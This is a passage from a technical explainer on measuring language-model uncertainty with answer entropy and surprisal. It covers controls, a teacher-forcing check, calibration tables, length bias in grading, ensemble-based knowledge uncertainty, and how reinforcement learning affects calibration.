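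The other control tests whether longer contexts lower entropy and surprisal regardless of content. For 100 GSM8K problems, the researchers shuffled the tokens in each partial chain, without changing its length, and sampled new answers. The correlation fell from 0.74 to about zero for the tuned Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.80 to 0.02 for the distilled DeepSeek model, so length alone doesn't produce the result. But shuffling tokens also turns the text into gibberish, so this control can't show whether the order of the steps matters. Shuffling whole sentences would test that better.

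The correlations also stayed positive for four models at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0, and with 32 samples instead of 16. They varied a fair amount, though, and for the tuned Gemma-2-2B they ranged from 0.39 to 0.62 across temperatures, with no clear trend.

### What else could raise the correlation

The researchers didn't test the assumption, because estimating the average gain from every point in every chain would have taken too much computation. A correlation along a whole chain doesn't measure that gain. It is positive when entropy and surprisal fall together, but also when they rise together, as when a model starts out fairly sure of the correct answer and then loses confidence in it. It also doesn't depend on the size of the changes, so a chain whose surprisal falls by 0.01 nats can have as high a correlation as one whose surprisal falls by 2 nats.

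Accuracy also affects the correlation, which tends to be positive when a chain settles on the correct answer and negative when it settles on a wrong one. In their later study of the same sixteen models, Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues found that instruction tuning raised accuracy. Part of the improvement from tuning may therefore reflect only that the tuned models were right more often.

Sampling noise can have the same effect even when nothing changes during the reasoning. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of about 0.9 throughout, and random variation makes that answer appear 15, 13 and 14 times in three sets of 16 samples. The estimated entropies are 0.23, 0.48 and 0.38 nats. The correlation between entropy and the correct answer's estimated surprisal is 0.99 if the frequent answer is correct and almost −1 if the rare answer is correct. Neither correlation is evidence about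 the reasoning. Estimating entropy from half of the samples and surprisal from the other half would remove most of this problem, but taking more samples would not.

### From sampled answers to teacher forcing

The experiment measured the entropy of sampled answers, so its results may not apply to answer-span entropy. Zhou and colleagues found that a model's immediate answer can differ from the one it gives after further reasoning. At 90 points where a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had the correct answer, they inserted a sentence that claimed to have found an error and gave a wrong answer instead. The model's answers were correct 32.2% of the time when it had to answer immediately and 93.6% of the time when it could keep reasoning. An immediate measurement could therefore show high confidence in the wrong answer at a point where nearly all sampled continuations would reach the correct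 one.

Grünefeld and colleagues come closer to teacher forcing. They had five models solve GSM8K and a set of logic problems, then measured the average token entropy over each model's own final answer at every point in its reasoning. Entropy tended to fall less on incorrect chains than on correct ones. Because these answers never contradict the chain, contradiction probably doesn't fully explain the similar gap that Guo found. But they didn't measure the probability of the correct answer, so the assumption remains untested for teacher-forced entropy.

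The sixteen models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and the largest has 34 billion parameters. Results for newer models are mostly indirect. In *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, Gwak, Son and Kim (2025) had Qwen3-8B write five solutions to each competition problem in a set. Choosing the solution with the lowest average entropy gave 60% accuracy, compared with an average of 67% across all solutions. They measured the entropy of the reasoning rather than of the answer, but the result is a reason not to assume that newer models pass the test.

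### A check for a particular model and task

Teacher forcing makes it possible to test an averaged version of the assumption at a reasonable cost. Each chain supplies one actual next step from each point, and averaging over many chains estimates the average gain across the whole task, though not at any single point. The check has five steps:

1. Generate one chain for each of about 200 questions with known answers, using the model, prompt and settings of the intended application. Set a token limit that nearly every chain finishes within.
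2. Split each chain into steps and add the same answer cue after each one. Leave out the step that first states the final answer and everything after it.
3. At each point, force the chain's own final answer and record its answer-span entropy. Then force the reference answer and record its surprisal, including other accepted wordings.
4. For every step, calculate the drop in entropy and the drop in reference surprisal, which is the gain for the correct answer.
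5. Average the gains over all the steps where entropy fell by more than 0.01 nats.

If the average is clearly above zero, falling entropy tends to mean that the correct answer is becoming more probable for this model and task. Forcing the reference for both measurements would make the check partly circular, because a reference that contradicts the chain can raise both entropy and surprisal. With one-token answers, a single pass gives both numbers and this problem doesn't occur.

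For 200 chains with ten usable steps each, the check takes 4,400 short measurements, not counting alternative wordings. Sampling 16 continuations at the same points would require generating 35,200 texts. Teacher forcing also gives exact probabilities, without sampling noise. It avoids the infinite surprisals that sampling often produces, when none of the 16 continuations is correct and the answer's estimated probability is therefore zero.

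The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Chains | Steps with falling entropy | Average gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Ending correctly | 800 | 0.30 |
| Ending incorrectly | 200 | −0.60 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.12 |

The model passes overall, but on the chains that end incorrectly, falling entropy usually means the correct answer is becoming less likely. The overall figure also depends on the mix of questions. If 40% of the steps came from incorrect chains, the average would be 0.6 × 0.30 − 0.4 × 0.60 = −0.06 nats, and the same model would fail. The check therefore needs questions as difficult as those in the application, with separate results for easy and hard ones. It also needs enough incorrect chains, and at 95% accuracy, 200 questions supply only about ten.

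Steps from the same chain aren't independent, so a confidence interval should come from resampling whole questions. Plotting the gains for individual chains is also useful, because an average gain of 0.12 nats can describe a model that improves slightly on most questions, or one that improves a lot on some and gets much worse on others. In their later study, Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues found that chains by the same model on the same dataset varied more than the averages for different models or datasets, on every measure of how the answer probabilities moved.

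As a control, the researcher can replace each chain with one of similar length from a different question and repeat the measurements. The average gain should drop to about zero. If it stays positive, the cue or the length of the context is probably lowering both numbers, and the original result isn't evidence about the reasoning.

If the check fails, it does little harm to a study of questions with known answers, because the researcher has the reference surprisal and can plot that instead. It matters much more to anyone who plans to use entropy on new questions, because they have no reference answer with which to check whether the model has become certain of a wrong answer.

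## Using answer entropy as a confidence score

A deployed model has no reference answer, so people usually use the answer it has just generated instead. The mean token entropy is the average of the token entropies over that answer.

As with pseudo-labels, this score can differ most from answer-span entropy when the model is wrong, and a confidence score is meant to catch those cases. A good result for one score is therefore only weak evidence for the other, so Guo's teacher-forced curves don't show how well mean token entropy would detect errors.

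Mean token entropy is easier to obtain. It needs no second pass, and you can approximate it with an interface that returns only the top 20 log probabilities for each generated token.

### Why entropy isn't the chance of being right

Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.8 and twenty others 0.01 each. The entropy is 0.8 × 0.223 + 20 × 0.01 × 4.605, or 1.10 nats. If it instead gives two tokens 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.69 nats. The first distribution has higher entropy even though its top token is much more likely, because the twenty unlikely tokens, which together hold a fifth of the probability, contribute 0.92 of the 1.10 nats.

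The entropy H sets a lower limit on the top token's probability. H is the average surprisal, and the top token has the lowest surprisal, so its probability is at least e^−H. At 0.69 nats, this limit is 0.5, but the top token's probability can be about 0.96 at the same entropy if the remaining probability is spread evenly over a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens.

Even the exact probability a model assigns to an answer can differ from the chance that the answer is correct, since the model can assign high probability to a wrong answer or split its probability among several ways of writing the right one.

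### Turning entropy into a confidence

The simplest solution is to measure how often the model is right at each level of entropy:

1. Collect several hundred questions with known answers from the intended application. Have the model answer them with the prompt and settings it will use in practice, and mark each answer as correct or incorrect.
2. Compute the mean token entropy of each answer.
3. Sort the answers by entropy and divide them into bins of equal size.
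4. Use the share of correct answers in each bin as the confidence for future answers with similar entropy.
5. Check the calibration error and AUROC on a separate set of labelled questions.

With 1,000 questions and invented results, the table might look like this:

| Mean token entropy (nats) | Answers | Correct | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 200 | 184 | 0.92 |
| 0.05–0.2 | 200 | 166 | 0.83 |
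| 0.2–0.5 | 200 | 138 | 0.69 |
| 0.5–1.0 | 200 | 102 | 0.51 |
| Above 1.0 | 200 | 62 | 0.31 |

A new answer with an entropy of 0.3 nats would get a confidence of 0.69. The 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points with 200 answers in the bin, but would be about 20 points with 20 answers, which is too wide to distinguish most neighbouring bins. If a bin has a higher share of correct answers than the next lower-entropy bin, the difference is usually due to chance, and merging the two bins is safer than trusting it.

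The last step needs separate questions because the calibration error on the original 1,000 is zero by construction. The procedure also needs labels to interpret the score as a probability, even though computing the score doesn't require any.

Binning can fix the score's calibration but not how well it ranks answers. The AUROC in this example is about 0.77 and depends only on the order of the bins. If entropy were unrelated to correctness, every bin would have a confidence of about 0.65, the model's overall accuracy. The score would then be well calibrated but useless, as in Pavlovic's cat example.

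A fixed formula is a poor replacement for labelled questions. Zhao's formula, for example, cannot give a confidence above 0.818, so it would be miscalibrated for any model that is right more than 81.8% of the time.

### Why the mapping doesn't transfer

The same entropy can correspond to very different accuracy across models and tasks. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 uncertainty methods on general knowledge questions (TriviaQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming. On TriviaQA, the calibration error of mean token entropy was 0.06 for one small model and 0.57 for another. These errors depend on how entropy was converted to confidence as well as on the models, but a gap this wide is a strong reason to fit the conversion separately for each model.

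Changing the prompt can matter as much as changing the model. When Qwen3-1.7B had to answer GSM8K questions directly, mean token entropy had a calibration error of 0.84 and an AUROC of 0.38, which is worse than guessing. When the prompt asked for reasoning first, the calibration error was 0.04 and the AUROC was 0.66. The paper's other results imply that accuracy rose from under 5% to about 70%. A mapping fitted to the direct answers would have given almost every reasoned answer a confidence near zero.

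Model size also affects the score. Ou and colleagues found lower uncertainty in larger models, which they call a scaling law, though they tested only two sizes from each of two model families. Replacing a model with a larger one could therefore move most answers into the low-entropy bins without a comparable gain in accuracy.

### Good ranking with poor calibration

The same benchmark shows that a score's ranking performance and its calibration can differ widely. The table compares mean token entropy with semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning, on TriviaQA questions that the models answered without reasoning.

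| Model | Token entropy, AUROC | Token entropy, ECE | Semantic entropy, AUROC | Semantic entropy, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.51 |

For Llama-3.2-1B, semantic entropy ranked answers much better than token entropy (AUROC 0.77 versus 0.58) but was much worse calibrated. Semantic entropy is clearly the better choice for selecting the least certain tenth of answers to send to a person, because only the ranking matters for that use. Neither score is good enough as it stands to tell a user that an answer is 70% likely to be right. Refitting could repair semantic entropy's calibration, but it would not raise token entropy's AUROC to 0.77.

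Semantic entropy doesn't always rank answers better than mean token entropy. On Qwen3-4B, mean token entropy was clearly better and used a fraction of the compute. A few labelled questions from the intended application are a better guide for choosing between them than a benchmark average.

The calibration error of 0.06 for Llama-3.2-3B is less impressive than it looks, because the model was right about half the time and its low error seems to come from confidences that were nearly all close to 0.5. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not), was 0.248, and giving every answer a confidence of 0.5 would score 0.25. In the worst bin, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.95, but the bin held too few answers to change the calibration error much.

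Some uses of an entropy score don't require a probability. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked models to reconsider their answers and compared the 20% of responses with the highest entropy in each subject with the rest. Reconsideration at high entropy improved accuracy on all three kinds of problem, and by 8.4 percentage points on MATH-500. Because they set the threshold separately for each subject, they didn't have to compare entropy on crossword clues with entropy on mathematics problems.

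### Entropy or the probability of the answer

The probability a model assigns to its own answer comes from the same distributions as the entropy, and it often predicts errors better than the entropy does. In the benchmark by Ou and colleagues, it had a higher AUROC than mean token entropy for three of the four models on TriviaQA, although the differences were at most four points.

Log probability's advantage over entropy was larger in an older study of translation and speech recognition. In *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, Malinin and Gales (2020) replaced a system's outputs with human references, starting with the most uncertain. They scored each uncertainty measure by how quickly quality improved, with 0% for a random order and 100% for a perfect order. For English to German translation, token entropy scored 28% and the log probability of the translation,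 divided by its length, scored 46%. For clean recorded speech, the scores were 61% and 66%.

They attribute the difference to what each number measures. Entropy is related to the chance of an error at a position, whichever token the system chose, while the chosen token's probability is related to the chance that this token is wrong. In translation, many words are often acceptable at the same point, so entropy can be high even when the chosen word is good. Speech usually has one correct transcription, so the two measures are closer. Saving both numbers takes no extra work, and comparing them on the labelled questions will show which ranks the answers better.

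### When the reasoning has already settled the answer

Reasoning models often reach a conclusion before they write the final answer. The answer tokens may then only repeat it, and their entropy will be low whether the conclusion is right or wrong.

This may explain a result from Raghu and Pandev. They tested three vision-language models on 300 questions from each of three benchmarks, and compared the entropy of correct and incorrect responses for all nine combinations of model and benchmark. When they averaged entropy over the answer alone, the direction and strength of the difference varied by model and benchmark, and in most combinations the difference was weak or correct responses had higher entropy. When they averaged over the whole response, including the reasoning, incorrect responses had higher entropy in all nine combinations, and every difference was statistically significant.

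The models generated these answers themselves, so the result doesn't show that teacher-forced entropy would be equally unstable. It is still a reason not to use the final answer's entropy as the only confidence score for a reasoning model, because that score leaves out the earlier points in the response where the model was still choosing between approaches.

Confidence based on entropy averaged over the whole response can still be almost as high for a wrong answer as for a right one. Raghu and Pandev describe two nearly identical questions about maps, one with an altered map. The model relied on what it had learned about the usual map and got the altered one wrong. Its entropy-based confidence was 87.2% for the wrong answer and 90.2% for the right one. The model's attention to the image separated the two cases much better, but adding attention to the score helped only on tasks that required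 looking at the image throughout.

### Length bias in the score and in the grading

Dividing an answer's total entropy by its number of tokens doesn't make the score independent of length. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) measured how uncertainty scores changed with output length for Llama 3.1 8B on translation, summarization and school mathematics. Total surprisal rose with length, but mean token entropy fell. One likely reason is that longer outputs contain a larger share of words that are easy to predict from the earlier text.

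The length correction fits a straight line to entropy against answer length and subtracts the line's prediction from each answer's entropy. Suppose the line predicts 0.40 nats for a 50-token answer and 0.20 for a 150-token answer. If both answers have an entropy of 0.30 nats, their corrected scores are −0.10 and +0.10. The model is therefore more certain of the short answer than is usual for that length, and less certain of the long one.

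This correction requires no labels, but it can remove useful information. In school mathematics, longer solutions are more often wrong because harder problems take more steps. Vashurin and colleagues therefore fitted a second line to quality against length, which requires labelled examples, and added its effect back to the uncertainty score. For translation, where quality hardly depended on length, they used only the first line.

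Length can also distort the grading. AUROC compares a score with labels of correct and incorrect, and the software that assigns these labels can have its own length bias. ROUGE-L, a common method, measures the overlap between an answer and the reference. If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is the city of Paris", only one of the nine words matches. The overlap score is 0.2, so software using the common threshold of 0.5 marks the correct answer as wrong.

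*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) shows why this does more damage than random mistakes. If half the answers are correct and a grader mislabels 10% of all answers at random, a true AUROC of 0.80 would appear as 0.74. Every confidence score's AUROC would move towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so the best score would still rank first.

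Grading errors related to length don't cancel out this way. If the grader marks long correct answers as wrong, total surprisal would look better at detecting mistakes than it is, because it rises with length. Mean token entropy tends to fall with length, so it would probably look worse than it is. The same grading error could therefore reverse the order of the two scores.

Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods with seven ways of grading answers, on four models and four datasets. Answer length alone was a competitive uncertainty score when the grading depended on word overlap, but it came last when a language model judged the answers. Four people also graded each of 450 answers, and the language model judges agreed with them more than the other grading methods did. Santilli and colleagues still recommend checking a judge against human grades on each new task, and warn against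 using the same model both as the judge and as part of the uncertainty score.

### What is left after controlling for length

Wrong answers from reasoning models tend to be longer even when grading is fair, so length still affects the comparison. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) measured how much of each score's performance comes from length. They tested three reasoning models with 24 to 31 billion parameters on four sets of questions, sorted the responses into ten groups by length, and computed the AUROC within each group. The table shows averages over the models and question sets.

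| Score | AUROC | AUROC at similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| Mean token entropy of the reasoning | 0.673 | 0.659 |
| Highest token entropy | 0.677 | 0.626 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.678 | 0.660 |
| U-Lens | 0.711 | 0.692 |

Before adjusting for response length, token count did slightly better than entropy. Among responses of similar length, token count was barely better than guessing, while mean token entropy lost only about 1.5 points, so mean entropy contains information that length doesn't. The highest token entropy in a response lost more, probably because a longer response has more chances to contain one very uncertain token.

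Semantic entropy was only 0.1 points ahead of mean token entropy at similar length, although it needed ten sampled answers. Ou and colleagues found a much larger advantage for the small Llama models. The two studies differ in their models, questions and use of reasoning, so they don't show which of these differences matters.

The best score, U-Lens, multiplies mean token entropy by a second signal from the model's internal activations. To compute this signal, Braun and colleagues built directions in the activations from words that express doubt or certainty, then measured how strongly the activations at the end of the model's reasoning pointed towards doubt. U-Lens beat each signal alone on all three models, so the activations evidently contain information about uncertainty that token entropy does not capture.

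All of these entropies are averaged over the reasoning, not over the final answer or a reference answer. They also predict correctness only moderately well. An AUROC of 0.66 means that a wrong response has lower entropy than a correct response of similar length about one time in three.

The adjusted figures are the right test of whether entropy measures anything beyond length. But a deployed system can use length too. If longer responses are more often wrong in the intended application, a confidence score based on both entropy and length should do better than one based on entropy alone.

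### Ambiguous questions and missing knowledge

Bolivia's capital could be either Sucre, the constitutional capital, or La Paz, the seat of government. A model that has learned this might give each city a probability of 0.5 when asked for the capital. It might also give 0.5 to each of two towns when asked where an obscure painter was born, because its training data didn't include the answer. The entropy is 0.69 nats in both cases, but the first question needs clarification, while the answer to the second needs to be looked up.

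Researchers call the first kind data uncertainty (aleatoric uncertainty), because it comes from the question or the task. The second is knowledge uncertainty (epistemic uncertainty), which more training data could reduce. A single next-token distribution can't distinguish the two, because it contains only the probabilities and not the reason for them. Sampling more answers from the same model doesn't distinguish them either, since for each question the samples would split evenly between two answers.

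Malinin and Gales separate the two with an ensemble, a group of models trained on the same data from different random starting points. The models should agree about a real ambiguity, because it is present in the data they all learned from. Where the data gave them little to learn from, they are more likely to disagree. The measure is:

knowledge uncertainty = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions

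Two models are enough to show how it works:

| | Ambiguous question | Missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| Second model | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.9 |
| Average prediction | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Total uncertainty (nats) | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Data uncertainty (nats) | 0.693 | 0.325 |
| Knowledge uncertainty (nats) | 0 | 0.368 |

The total is the same in both columns, so only the disagreement between the models distinguishes the two cases. The method can still fail if all the models learned the same mistake, because they would then agree on it.

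Malinin and Gales tested these measures with an ensemble of ten English-to-German translation models. They gave the ensemble ordinary English sentences and several kinds of unfamiliar input, and measured how well each measure of uncertainty separated the two. AUROC here is the chance that an unfamiliar sentence has higher uncertainty than an ordinary one. The uncertainties are averages of token-level values over the ensemble's own translations. For knowledge uncertainty, the table uses a variant called reverse mutual information, which also measures disagreement between the models.

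| Unfamiliar input | Total uncertainty | Knowledge uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| English with the words shuffled | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| German sentences | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| French sentences | 0.26 | 0.72 |

Total uncertainty did worse than chance on French and German. When given a sentence in the wrong language, the models often copied it to the output with high confidence, since copying is very predictable. Entropy was therefore lower on input the models couldn't translate than on input they could. A confidence table fitted on English sentences would have assigned these copies some of its highest confidences.

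These were small translation models from 2020, and current language models can handle both languages. The same failure can still occur when an unfamiliar input triggers a predictable response, such as repeating part of the question. Training ten large language models to detect it would be very expensive. A cheaper precaution is to include unusual inputs among the labelled questions and check whether low entropy still goes with correct answers.

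### How further training changes the score

Pretraining and reinforcement learning reward different probabilities. Suppose a question type has two possible answers, and the model's best guess is right 70% of the time. Next-token training penalises surprisal, and the average penalty is lowest, at 0.61 nats, when the model gives its best guess a probability of 0.7. Raising that probability to 0.99 would increase the average penalty to 1.39 nats, because wrong guesses would be penalised much more heavily.

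Now suppose the model samples an answer and earns 1 point if it is correct and 0 otherwise, and that its best guess is right 70% of the time. If the model gives that guess a probability of 0.7, its average reward is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.58. If it gives the guess a probability of 1, the average reward is 0.70. Rewarding only correctness therefore favours putting all the probability on the best guess. Entropy then falls to zero, and the model's probabilities no longer reflect how often it is right. Real training usually includes other terms that limit this change, so the probability may not reach 1.

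Results from finished models fit this argument only partly. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) tested up to 20 models on science and mathematics questions, collecting 685,000 responses. In one experiment, they used the probability of the chosen option's letter as the confidence score. Many instruction-tuned models put nearly all the probability on a single letter, whatever the question, and calibration was generally worse than in the base models, though Mistral's models were an exception.

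Müller and colleagues did not test mean token entropy. But with one-letter answers, probabilities this extreme make the entropy close to zero on almost every question, so neither the probability nor the entropy would help much in finding mistakes. Calibration error can still be low if these near-identical confidences happen to match the model's overall accuracy.

Reasoning models differed by developer. The letter probabilities of gpt-oss and Magistral were as extreme as those of the instruction-tuned models. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept more spread-out probabilities and were calibrated about as well as the base models or better. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain this, but they compared finished models without access to the training details, so they can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the training data or the style of reasoning.

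The second experiment tested four other confidence scores on full written responses. Asking the model how confident it was and combining token probabilities both worked poorly. The only well-calibrated score was the share of ten sampled responses that reached the same conclusion.

A model can have extreme token probabilities and still have well-calibrated agreement across its chains of reasoning. Suppose seven out of ten chains end in A and three end in B, and the model assigns 99% probability to the conclusion of whichever chain it has just produced. The entropy of the final letter is 0.056 nats for every chain, but the agreement is only 70%. The uncertainty is about which conclusion the reasoning will reach, and the entropy after a single chain doesn't measure that.

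Agreement is therefore the safer starting point for a model with extreme probabilities, if generating ten responses is acceptable. It doesn't guarantee good calibration in every setting. Ou and colleagues also used sampled answers to measure semantic entropy, and their calibration errors on TriviaQA were between 0.31 and 0.66. However, those models were smaller and answered without reasoning, and semantic entropy has to be converted into a confidence score, while agreement can be used directly. When Qwen3-1.7B reasoned first, the calibration error of its semantic entropy fell from 0.66 to 0.09.

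Measuring the effect of reinforcement learning directly would require following one model through training. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro used a setup close to this. They saved a model every 50 steps of reinforcement learning, had each checkpoint solve the same problems, and recorded the average entropy of the reasoning and the answer separately. Fitting the confidence table at the first checkpoint and testing it at each later one would show how quickly the table becomes inaccurate.
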